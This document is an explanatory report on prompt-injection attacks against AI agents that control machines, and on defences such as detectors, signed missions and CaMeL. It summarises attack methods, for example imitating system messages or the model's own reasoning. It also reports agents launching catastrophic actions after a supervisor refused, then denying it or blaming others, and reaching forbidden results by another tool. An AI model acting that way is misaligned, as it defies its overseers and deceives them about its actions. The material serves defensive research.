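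The attackers' common strategies resemble the failures in the log table. Some attackers imitated a system message that added an exception to one rule, to make a forbidden action look exempt. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the model appeared to have already considered and approved the action. A third group made the session appear to have restarted under different conditions.

Zou and colleagues also built a benchmark from the successful attacks and tested it on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. Most models broke nearly all their policies within 10 to 100 attempts. The attacks were chosen from the best, so the results are close to what a well-prepared attacker could achieve, but they are little guide to what a casual one could.

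### Exceeding authority without an attacker

Agents can exceed their authority without being attacked. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations in which 12 models faced a crisis in a war or a biology laboratory. The agent chose from a fixed list of actions, one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. A second model described the results of each action, which were bad three times out of four to keep up the pressure on the agent.

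Of the runs, 4,800 tested whether the agent would take the catastrophic action. Most models took it, in 13 to 99 per cent of runs depending on the model and scenario. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never took it in the war scenarios.

These rates are weaker evidence about authorisation than they first appear, because the agent had full authority in these runs. Its instructions only encouraged it to ask a supervisor if it was unsure, so launching without asking broke no rule. Some agents did ask the supervisor, who always refused, and then launched anyway. These cases made up between 0 and 80 per cent of the catastrophic runs, depending on the model and scenario.

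In a smaller follow-up, Xu and colleagues tested a real authorisation rule by requiring the supervisor's permission in GPT-4o's system prompt, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. Violations became rare. The worst result came from a war of defence in which the supervisor gave no clear answer. GPT-4o launched in 10 of those 1,000 runs, twice without asking and eight times after asking. When the supervisor clearly refused, it launched in 8 runs, three of them after the refusal.

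A sentence in the prompt can therefore work about 99 per cent of the time under heavy pressure, which would be good enough for many office tasks but not for a weapon. The simulations included no attacker trying to make the agent launch. They also had no check between the model's choice and the launch, so they don't show what would happen if a launch required a valid code from someone else.

The other 9,600 runs continued from cases where the agent had launched without asking, and a supervisor wanted an explanation. The agent could admit the launch, deny it, answer vaguely or blame somebody else. In 91 per cent of the combinations of model and scenario that reached this stage, at least some runs ended in one of the three dishonest answers. Blaming somebody else was usually the most common of these. An agent's account of whether it had permission is therefore poor evidence, which is another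 reason to keep separate logs.

### Results from newer models

The competition and the crisis simulations both used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist human attackers much better. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 27.1 per cent, which is a share of sessions rather than attempts.

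The rules were also stricter, since an attack usually counted as successful only if it left no clue in the agent's final answer. More than 8,000 attacks met the conditions. An officer at the depot who reads only the agent's summary could see a normal report after the gate had opened for the wrong lorry.

Automated attackers do better than people. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks written by people in such competitions now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models. They used groups of cooperating AI agents to write new attacks, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34 scenarios when attacking another copy of itself, and in 90 to 99 when attacking six other models.

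Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so the figures describe the models alone. The result is still especially relevant to agents that control machines, because a command to open a gate usually looks as ordinary as the tool calls the attacker tried to trigger, which were unrelated to the user's task and mostly harmless.

Agents also still work around rules when no attacker is involved. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that most models usually respected a plain refusal, but when the refusal came with a well-meant hint about how to continue, they often reached the forbidden result through another tool.

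### Injection as an authorisation failure

Many researchers treat prompt injection as a problem of language, in which a model fails to recognise malicious text. Surapani and colleagues argue in their review of 89 sources that indirect injection is better understood as an authorisation failure:

1. Authority starts with a person, who gives an agent a task. The agent may pass part of the task to other agents, and a tool finally carries out the action.
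2. Tools also return text, such as emails and web pages. The person has allowed the agent to read this text but not to take orders from it.
3. If the agent follows an order in the text anyway, the next tool receives a valid credential. The attacker is now using the person's authority, as in the confused deputy problem.
4. The possible damage therefore depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, rather than on how clever the text is.
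5. The remedy is to check each action against what the person delegated, whatever prompted the action.

In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then to send an email. Software outside the model blocks both actions because the task covered only reading the calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text. The software can do this without detecting that the invitation is an attack.

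The position of the check also matters in this example. A check at the email service would receive only a valid credential and an outside address, so it would have to either block all outside email or allow this message. A check beside the agent could detect that the request came from an invitation, but it would miss a call that reached the email service by another route.

The calendar example is a thought experiment, but Hossen's results support the remedy. In every attack run with the gate in place, the agents were misled, yet the unauthorised action never went through. A classifier that looks for malicious text can't offer the same assurance, because an attacker can keep rewording the text.

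Surapani and colleagues go too far when they place the vulnerability in the structure of authority rather than in the input. An attack needs both a misled model and unchecked authority, and the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the other models shows how much the model can matter. The researchers accept this in practice by recommending training as a first filter. The better argument for their view is that a designer can guarantee a check on authority but can only reduce the chance that text misleads the model.

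Their remedy also works best when the task is narrow. Writing a summary never requires sending an email, so an agent can refuse to send one and still finish the task. At the depot, every legitimate gate opening starts with delivery papers that an outsider wrote. A rule against any action that comes from untrusted text would block all of these deliveries, and the staff would soon disable the rule. The check needs to compare the papers with a trustworthy source, such as the depot's own order records.

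An order like "deal with this morning's deliveries" also doesn't specify which actions it authorises. Surapani and colleagues discuss using a language model to translate such orders into precise permissions, but they point out that the model would then write the rules that govern it, and a prompt injection could make it write overly broad permissions.

### When the authorised person is deceived

The argument applies least to false information. Suppose altered papers list a pallet of the wrong medical supplies as the right one. The agent accurately reports what is in the papers, and the duty officer orders the agent to release the pallet to a field hospital. The officer has the authority to give that order, the agent carries it out exactly, and every record matches, so an authorisation check at any of the four placements would pass the action.

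Surapani and colleagues discuss a related gap, which is that a signed order doesn't prove the signer intended each action that followed. The deceived officer is a different case, because the officer did intend the release but was acting on a false belief.

When assigning blame afterwards, it may be right to treat approval obtained by deception as invalid, much as a patient's consent doesn't count if the doctor lied about the operation. But software can't check authorisation defined this way, because it would need to know whether everything the officer had read was true. It is more practical to define authorisation narrowly and check the facts separately, for example by scanning the pallet's own barcode or phoning the supplier. People who approve actions also miss errors they could have caught, which is a separate problem.

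The argument also doesn't cover attacks that produce no action. Surapani and colleagues take the tool call as their unit of analysis, but an attacker who persuades the agent to leave the gate shut causes no tool call. An authorisation check also has nothing to refuse when a military planning system only writes recommendations, because its final answer isn't a tool call.

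## Training and filtering models to resist injection

The false line on the depot's delivery papers got a lorry through the gate because the model accepted it as true and the gate server ran no check. Adding that check fixes the server, while AI developers work on making models less likely to accept claims or follow instructions in text from strangers.

Developers have four main defences against prompt injection. They can train the model to rank instructions by source, or train it on examples of attacks. They can mark which text in the prompt to trust, which is called spotlighting. They can also run detectors, which are separate programs that examine what goes into the model or what it proposes to do. All four can interfere with legitimate work.

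### Ranking instructions by source

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the sources of text in a prompt by authority. The system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool results such as web pages. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a way to teach a model this ranking. The developer trains the model on prompts in which two sources conflict and rewards it for obeying the higher-ranked one. The training also includes prompts in which the sources agree, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore all lower-ranked sources.

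The result is a tendency rather than a rule enforced by software, and it depends on the model recognising where each piece of text came from. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence the model more than its marker does. A hierarchy also only helps when sources conflict. The line on the delivery papers, for example, reported an approval without giving an order.

A model is more likely to follow injected instructions when they appear where it expects trusted text. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, resists injection through web pages and tools better than its predecessor but is worse at resisting injection through text that users paste in, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). If an officer pastes a haulier's email into a request, the model may treat instructions in the email as the officer's own. Models may give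 even more weight to text in their own reasoning. In August 2026 Willison described research in which models were much more likely to follow instructions that had got into their reasoning. The researchers could not repeat the attack after they reported it to the model providers.

Training a model to rank instructions by source can make it ignore legitimate instructions from low-ranked sources. For example, a pump's manual may include a step to close a valve before removing the cover. The model receives the manual as a tool result, and if it applies the ranking too strictly, it could leave that step out.

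### Training on attacks

*Adversarial training* shows the model examples of injections along with the right response, carrying on with the user's request. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini to ignore them. In one email test reported by SecurityWeek, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5.

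Google DeepMind says the training did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate coding requests related to cyber security. The two changes may have separate causes, since developers train a new model for many things at once.

### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting* needs no training. Software puts a marker around the untrusted text or repeats one throughout it, and the system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as material to work on, never as instructions. Some versions mark the trusted text instead. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request.

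Putting markers around a document has little downside, but inserting them throughout the text can corrupt exact strings, which matters when the agent has to copy an order number from a delivery note. The method also depends on provenance labels, because the software has to know which text is untrusted before it can mark it. A sign in a camera image has no text characters to mark. The software could label the whole image as untrusted, but a drone's planner would still need to use what the image shows.

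### Detectors for inputs and actions

An input detector checks a web page or email before the model acts on it and blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. An action detector checks the tool call the model proposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes using both. Its "prompt injection probes" inspect tool results, and a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks.

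Another detector, Data Sentinel, gives a model the suspect text and a secret key to repeat, and treats the text as malicious if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times. The second run takes extra time and computing power, which a moving vehicle may not have.

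False alarms are the main drawback of any detector. If the depot's agent reads 300 documents a day and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it will hold up three genuine documents a day, more than a thousand a year. With only two attempted attacks a year, almost every alarm will be false, and the staff will want to make the detector less sensitive, which lets more attacks through.

A detector aimed at one danger can also block unrelated work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that safeguards against cyberattacks lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The points were lost on tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Those safeguards target misuse rather than injection, but an injection detector can lower a model's score in the same way.

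Action detectors allow some dangerous actions and block some legitimate ones. In a study by Anthropic, auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of a set of clearly dangerous commands and allowed the other 11 per cent. When Rehberger attacked Anthropic's coding agent, the agent sometimes noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. At the depot, a detector that made both mistakes would let the drone launch and then block the order to land.

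### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Most of these defences performed very well in their designers' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that those tests were too easy because designers used either a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one.

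The team used three kinds of automated attack and a fourth in which more than 500 people competed online to break the defences. For each defence, it chose the attack it thought most likely to work. It set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much computation that would take.

Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

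| Defence | Type | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Succeeded in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Input detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Input detector | 71% |
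| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent, and MetaSecAlign 2 per cent. The study's other two defences, which were meant to stop jailbreaks, also failed at least 96 per cent of the time.

Taken together, the human competitors succeeded in every scenario in a subset that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The humans found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone.

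The attacks on StruQ and MetaSecAlign mostly imitated a system prompt, and the models confused the sources of their instructions, which an instruction hierarchy is supposed to prevent. The detectors failed because many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes about a company policy or a required step. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine notes, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

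The attackers had some help, because the automated search could see each detector's confidence scores, which a real target would normally hide. But a hostile state could get similar help by obtaining a copy of a widely available detector and practising on it in private. The defences also protected models from 2025 or earlier, and each was tested on its own benchmark, so PIGuard's 71 per cent doesn't show that it is better than the rest. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

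Google DeepMind had already seen the same pattern on a smaller scale when adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou similarly concluded from the 2025 competition that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. An engineer who reads that a product blocks 99 per cent of injections should therefore ask who wrote the injections and whether they had seen the product beforehand.

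### The developers' own figures

Anthropic now tests its models against adaptive attackers and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* as a reason. Its results for Claude Fable 5.1, released ten weeks before the current Fable 5.2, show how much the number depends on the test:

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from competitions | 1 | 0.1% | Not tested |
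| Same attacks | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, older adaptive attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 10 scenarios | 0%; 0 scenarios |

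The safeguards were the probes and, in the browsing test, also the action classifier. The perfect browsing score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them for Fable 5.1 or for auto mode. Anthropic considers the coding tests harsher than real life, since the attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually know less about the target and risk detection each time they fail.

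The high coding figures come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that Anthropic's cyberattack classifier flags. The stronger attacker's texts triggered the classifier about 64 per cent of the time, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the attacker's instructions. However, those requests may have been easier to handle, because the classifier had already diverted the ones that looked most like hacking.

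One safeguard had thus sent the attacker to a weaker model. A buyer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would not always get that resistance, so anyone who connects such a model to a machine needs to know which model responds when a classifier is triggered.

On the fixed attacks, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Most others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. The conditions were not identical, since the other companies' models may have had extra safeguards switched on.

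OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6 Astra, against attacks in its own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on Sol, 3.32 on Terra and 2.94 on Luna. The gap is a problem for agents that control machines, because their attackers will mostly use indirect attacks.

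The closest equivalent for Gemini 4 is the test by Kurakin and colleagues. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario and Google's external defences turned off.

### Cameras, robots and industrial tools

Anthropic's injection tests for Fable 5.1 covered coding, office-style tools, computer screens and web browsers. None involved a camera, a robot or an industrial controller. Some browsing attacks reached the model as screenshots, so the tests included text in pictures, but a screenshot is sharp and flat and lacks the surroundings that a camera would capture in a street or warehouse.

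The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed came closest to involving an effector. Its targets included smart home controllers, according to Gray Swan, the firm that ran it. Models are also getting better at operating machines, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations. The published sign experiments mostly used older models, so an engineer with a new one on a patrol drone has to either test or guess how it would respond to a sign.

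### Can developers fix the flaw in the model?

David C argued in his article for the National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never remove the flaw completely. Training can improve a model's guesses about which text is data and which is an instruction, but they remain guesses.

Some of Anthropic's staff are much more optimistic. In the summer of 2026 Cat Wu, who works on its coding agent, told Willison "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 very hard to inject successfully. Test results support their view. In February, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded against it 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th, as VentureBeat reported. With safeguards, the second figure was still 57.1 per cent. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios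 out of 14. By September, Fable 5.1 was failing in two of 14. The tests may not have been identical, but it is hard to attribute so large a drop in seven months to that alone.

The coding results suggest the opposite. The older adaptive attacker succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its attempts on Opus 5. The stronger one, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 per cent, and with the probes switched on it still broke all 40 scenarios at least once. Some of those successes came through the fallback model, but others were against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic published this less than six weeks after Cherny's remark. Opus 5 had not got worse in the meantime, and the earlier figure had depended as much on the attacker's strength as on the model's resistance.

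The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because David C's view is consistent with a large fall in attack success rates. Nasr and colleagues point out that no test can prove a defence sound, even though a test can break one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

A model that kept its injection success rate low through several rounds of outside testing, as attackers improved, would settle the question. Fable 5.1's 2,826 refusals are a promising start. Current evidence supports the claim that injection has become much harder against the best models, but nobody can yet put a lasting upper limit on its success rate.

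### Email assistants and effectors

A low rate of successful injections may be good enough for an email assistant. If an attacker sends the same message to a thousand inboxes and one assistant in a thousand obeys, the attack affects one user. The provider can warn that user, revoke whatever access the attacker gained and train the next model on the message. Companies already handle spam and phishing this way.

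The attacker at the depot needs the gate to open only once, on a night they choose, and retraining the model afterwards will not recover the stolen stock. They can also try again after a failed attempt, because an injected instruction on a delivery note may go unnoticed if the agent does not follow it.

A low average attack success rate can also hide a few texts that work nearly every time, like the two that got past RIPA's filter. An attacker who finds one can use it on every machine that runs the same model, so a fleet of identical drones would fail together.

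The tolerable rate of successful attacks therefore depends on what the agent controls. Any of the models above could run a robot that sorts plastic fruit. If the agent controls the gate to an ammunition store, the model's resistance helps by reducing the number of attacks that reach the separate check that secures the gate.

### When the agent has to follow what it reads

In nearly all of these tests, the user asks for one thing, the planted text contains an unrelated instruction, and the right response is to ignore the planted text. A 2026 survey of prompt injection research drew attention to a different kind of task, in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it reads.

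Software projects contain many instructions that a coding agent is meant to follow. When asked to run a project's tests, the agent reads the project's documentation and does what it says. Willison imagines documentation that tells the agent to run a malicious setup tool first, and he can't see how any version of auto mode would catch it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, warns that defence and intelligence agencies face this danger when they use AI agents to check untrusted software for flaws, because the agent has to read material that may contain an attack.

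Physical work is often the same. A maintenance robot follows a work order, and the depot's agent decides whether to open the gate by reading papers that a stranger handed over. All four defences struggle here:

- An instruction hierarchy ranks the papers last, but the job is to act on them.
- Adversarial training teaches the model to carry on with the user's request, and the user's request was to deal with whatever the papers say.
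- Spotlighting marks the genuine line and the false one alike.
- A detector sees a registration number and a request for entry, which is what every delivery note contains.

A strict model would turn away genuine lorries, and a lenient one would admit the attacker's. More training can't solve this problem, because the two lorries differ in the depot's order records and not in the text.

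## Enforcing authorisation outside the language model

The depot's order records list the lorries due each morning, so software that reads those records can recognise an unexpected lorry even when the model has accepted its papers. In general, a language model may propose actions but should not be able to grant itself the authority to carry them out. A person with that authority sets permissions in advance, and software outside the model blocks any proposed action that those permissions do not cover.

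Chepuri and Srivastava apply this principle to robots in AuthGuard-R, a design from September 2026. They assume an attacker fully controls the planner, so the design does not rely on the model's resistance to injection.

### The signed mission

AuthGuard-R turns an operator's order into a signed record in four steps:

1. A program called the mission compiler converts the request into a fixed set of fields. It may use a language model to suggest the values.
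2. Fixed rules check the fields, and the compiler asks the operator about anything missing or ambiguous. "Bring the package to the office" fails until the operator has identified one package and one office.
3. The operator reads the structured version and confirms it.
4. Software signs the record with the operator's key. Any later change to a field makes the signature invalid.

For the hospital delivery described earlier, the mission would look roughly like this:

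| Field | Hospital mission |
|---|---|
| Robot | The identity of this delivery robot, so that no other robot can use the mission |
| Actions | Navigate, carry, use obstacle sensors |
| Object | One particular medicine package |
| Regions | Pharmacy desk, public corridor, Nurse Station 101 |
| Limits | Maximum values for settings such as speed and force |
| Time window | Ends at 14:30 |
| Approval level | One operator, with more people required for riskier actions |

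The mission forbids anything it doesn't list, such as filming or entering a private office. A registry records when each mission finishes or expires, so an attacker can't reuse an old order.

### A provenance rule for each field

Every value that reaches the planner has a provenance label: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval (documents and web pages), memory or model. The policy lists which sources may change each field. For example, only an operator or supervisor can change the destination, while a trusted sensor can update the robot's current position. Text from a camera or a web page can describe the surroundings, but neither that text nor the model's own output can change the mission.

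A rule for each field is more useful than a single level of trust for the whole prompt. The robot needs its camera to find a clear route, but it must not accept a new destination from the camera.

Ordinary software has to attach the source labels, because a misled planner could name the wrong source. Chepuri and Srivastava's test software did this. It would be harder in a working robot, because once a language model has combined several sources, other software can't reliably determine which of them produced a particular word in its output. A gate that compares the proposed destination with the signed one avoids the problem, since a wrong destination fails the check whatever its label.

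### Two gates and the notice about Station 103

A program called the normaliser converts the planner's output into a standard form with the type of action, object, destination, settings and sources. It rejects an ambiguous value instead of guessing. Two independent programs, an authorisation gate and a safety gate, then check the action. The robot carries it out only if

S(s, a) = 1 and a ∈ Π_M(s, t).

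As before, S(s, a) is 1 when action *a* is safe in state *s* of the robot and its surroundings, and Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that the signed mission *M* authorises in that state at time *t*. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to".

When the hospital robot's planner accepts the notice redirecting it from Station 101 to Station 103, the gates treat the two destinations as follows:

| Check | Station 101 | Station 103 |
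|---|---|---|
| Route free of collisions and within speed limits | Yes | Yes |
| S(s, a) | 1 | 1 |
| Correct robot, package and time | Yes | Yes |
| Destination matches the signed mission | Yes | No |
| Source of the destination | Operator | Camera |
| a ∈ Π_M(s, t) | Yes | No |
| Robot goes there | Yes | No |

The new route is safe, so the safety gate accepts it and only the authorisation gate stops the robot. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator can sign a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination, and the same route will pass both gates.

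### The 240 trials

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the design with two fairly small models as planners. In each trial, the planner received a mission and an injected observation, such as camera text or an audio transcript, meant to change the mission. Half the trials used an injection from a fixed template, and in the other half a second copy of the same model rewrote the injection after receiving the planner's response.

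| Planner | Injection | Planner followed it | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

Qwen followed the injections far more often than Claude, but the gate rejected every resulting action from both models. This supports keeping authorisation outside the model, since an operator could then change models without changing the protection.

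The perfect score is less impressive as a test of security because a trial counted as a deviation only if the planner changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate checks those same fields. A score below 109 would have meant a bug in the software or a mistake in the mission. Testing 109 cases also can't rule out rare failures.

One early run exposed such a mistake. The planner proposed returning to base, which the mission was supposed to allow only when the battery was low. Nobody had included that condition, so the gate accepted the action. After the researchers added it, the gate rejected the action.

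There is little evidence that the gate allows legitimate work. It accepted all seven harmless actions in a separate set of handwritten tests, but seven is too few to estimate how often it would block legitimate actions in a busy hospital. No robot moved in any of these experiments, and Chepuri and Srivastava leave tests in a full simulator or robot control system for future work.

### What the proofs guarantee

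The main proof sets an upper limit on an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate:

P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision).

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from the mission before signing it, and a collision is a pair of different missions with the same fingerprint. With modern cryptography, both probabilities are negligible. The planner does not appear in the formula, so the limit holds even if the planner follows every injected instruction.

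The proof assumes that the program that decides whether an action belongs to Π_M is correct. The other guarantees depend on similar assumptions:

| Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| The gate accepts only actions that the signed mission authorises | The checking program is correct and nobody has stolen the signing key |
| A finished mission cannot run again | The registry keeps its records after a crash and nobody restores an old copy |
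| A mission for one robot does not work on another | Each robot has an identity that an attacker cannot alter |
| Text from a camera, web page or model cannot change the mission | The gate takes the mission's fields only from the signed record |
| Every action carried out is both authorised and safe | The safety gate is correct, the sensors give the true state, and no command can bypass the gates |

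The assumptions in the right-hand column are matters of engineering that cryptography can't establish. For example, if the normaliser gives two different tool calls the same standard form, the gate could approve one while the robot carries out the other, even though nobody forged anything. The last row also rules out the common shortcut of letting the controller run the planner's commands directly whenever the gate crashes.

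### RoboGuard as a safety gate

AuthGuard-R needs a separate safety gate to compute S(s, a). Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a candidate called RoboGuard, which works in three stages:

1. A designer writes general rules, such as not harming people. The robot maintains a map of the regions and objects around it.
2. A separate language model, which never sees the user's request, applies the rules to the map. It writes precise constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. If a person appears in a corridor, it might forbid the robot from entering.
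3. An ordinary program checks the planner's proposal against the constraints. It passes a plan that satisfies them and otherwise substitutes safe behaviour.

In the tests, a user tried to jailbreak the robot into doing something harmful, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit. In simulation, the strongest of the attacks prepared in advance made the robot carry out an unsafe plan 92.3 per cent of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. An adaptive attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time. On a real wheeled robot, the same type of attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and none with it. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running.

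The third stage provably enforces the constraints it receives, so failures come from the second stage, when the language model omits a constraint or writes a wrong one. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent in one set of environments. RoboGuard therefore still depends partly on a language model.

Ravichandran and colleagues did not test planted text. RoboGuard's second model is protected from the user's prompt but still reads the map, which the robot builds partly from its camera. Iranmanesh and Liu's stickers put false labels into a robot's map, and a false label that hid a person could remove the constraint that protects that person. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. The three rules they tested covered privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, so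 RoboGuard would probably accept the route to Station 103.

### Six design patterns

AuthGuard-R lets the planner read anything and then checks what it proposes. A developer can also restrict what untrusted text can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent around the rule that once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The depot examples are hypothetical.

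| Pattern | How it works | Depot example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The officer types a request and the model selects "close gate" |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The agent plans to read the papers, check the order and report to the officer |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One model per delivery note returns only an order number |
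| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while another reads untrusted text and has none | The planner handles the papers' contents only as a named variable |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The program opens the gate only if the order number is in the records |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes text from the prompt once the agent no longer needs it | The driver's message is gone before the agent writes its shift notes |

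Each pattern makes the agent less flexible. An action-selector is immune to injected text in the results of its actions, but it also can't respond to those results. With plan-then-execute, injected text can't add a step, but it can change the details of a planned step, such as the contents of a report. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific jobs, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. None of their ten case studies involves a machine with an effector.

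### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a full implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged language model reads the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted text.
2. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs.
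3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each extracted value with a record of where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

At the depot, the program might extract an order number from the papers, look it up in the records and open the gate if a delivery is due. An injected line could make the quarantined model return a false order number, but it could not make the program launch the drone, because the program has no such step. CaMeL also makes provenance easier to track than AuthGuard-R does, because the value from the papers stays in a labelled variable and never passes through the planning model.

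A false number that matches a real order would still open the gate. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, because the attacker selects among steps that the program already contains. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's site, because the program included a step for dismissing cookie notices. A drone's program would have the same weakness if it chose between steps based on camera images.

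CaMeL is also weak when the task is to obey a document. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the file could choose any of them. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off. An order to "do whatever the delivery papers require" could lead to the same kind of program.

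### CaMeL's cost in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

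Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before any data arrived. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches it already has. In several runs, a supporting agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the main program continued without detecting the substitution. If the program controlled a valve, the same error could make it adjust the valve based on the level in the wrong tank.

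Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's policy checks blocked every attack at a large cost in completed tasks.

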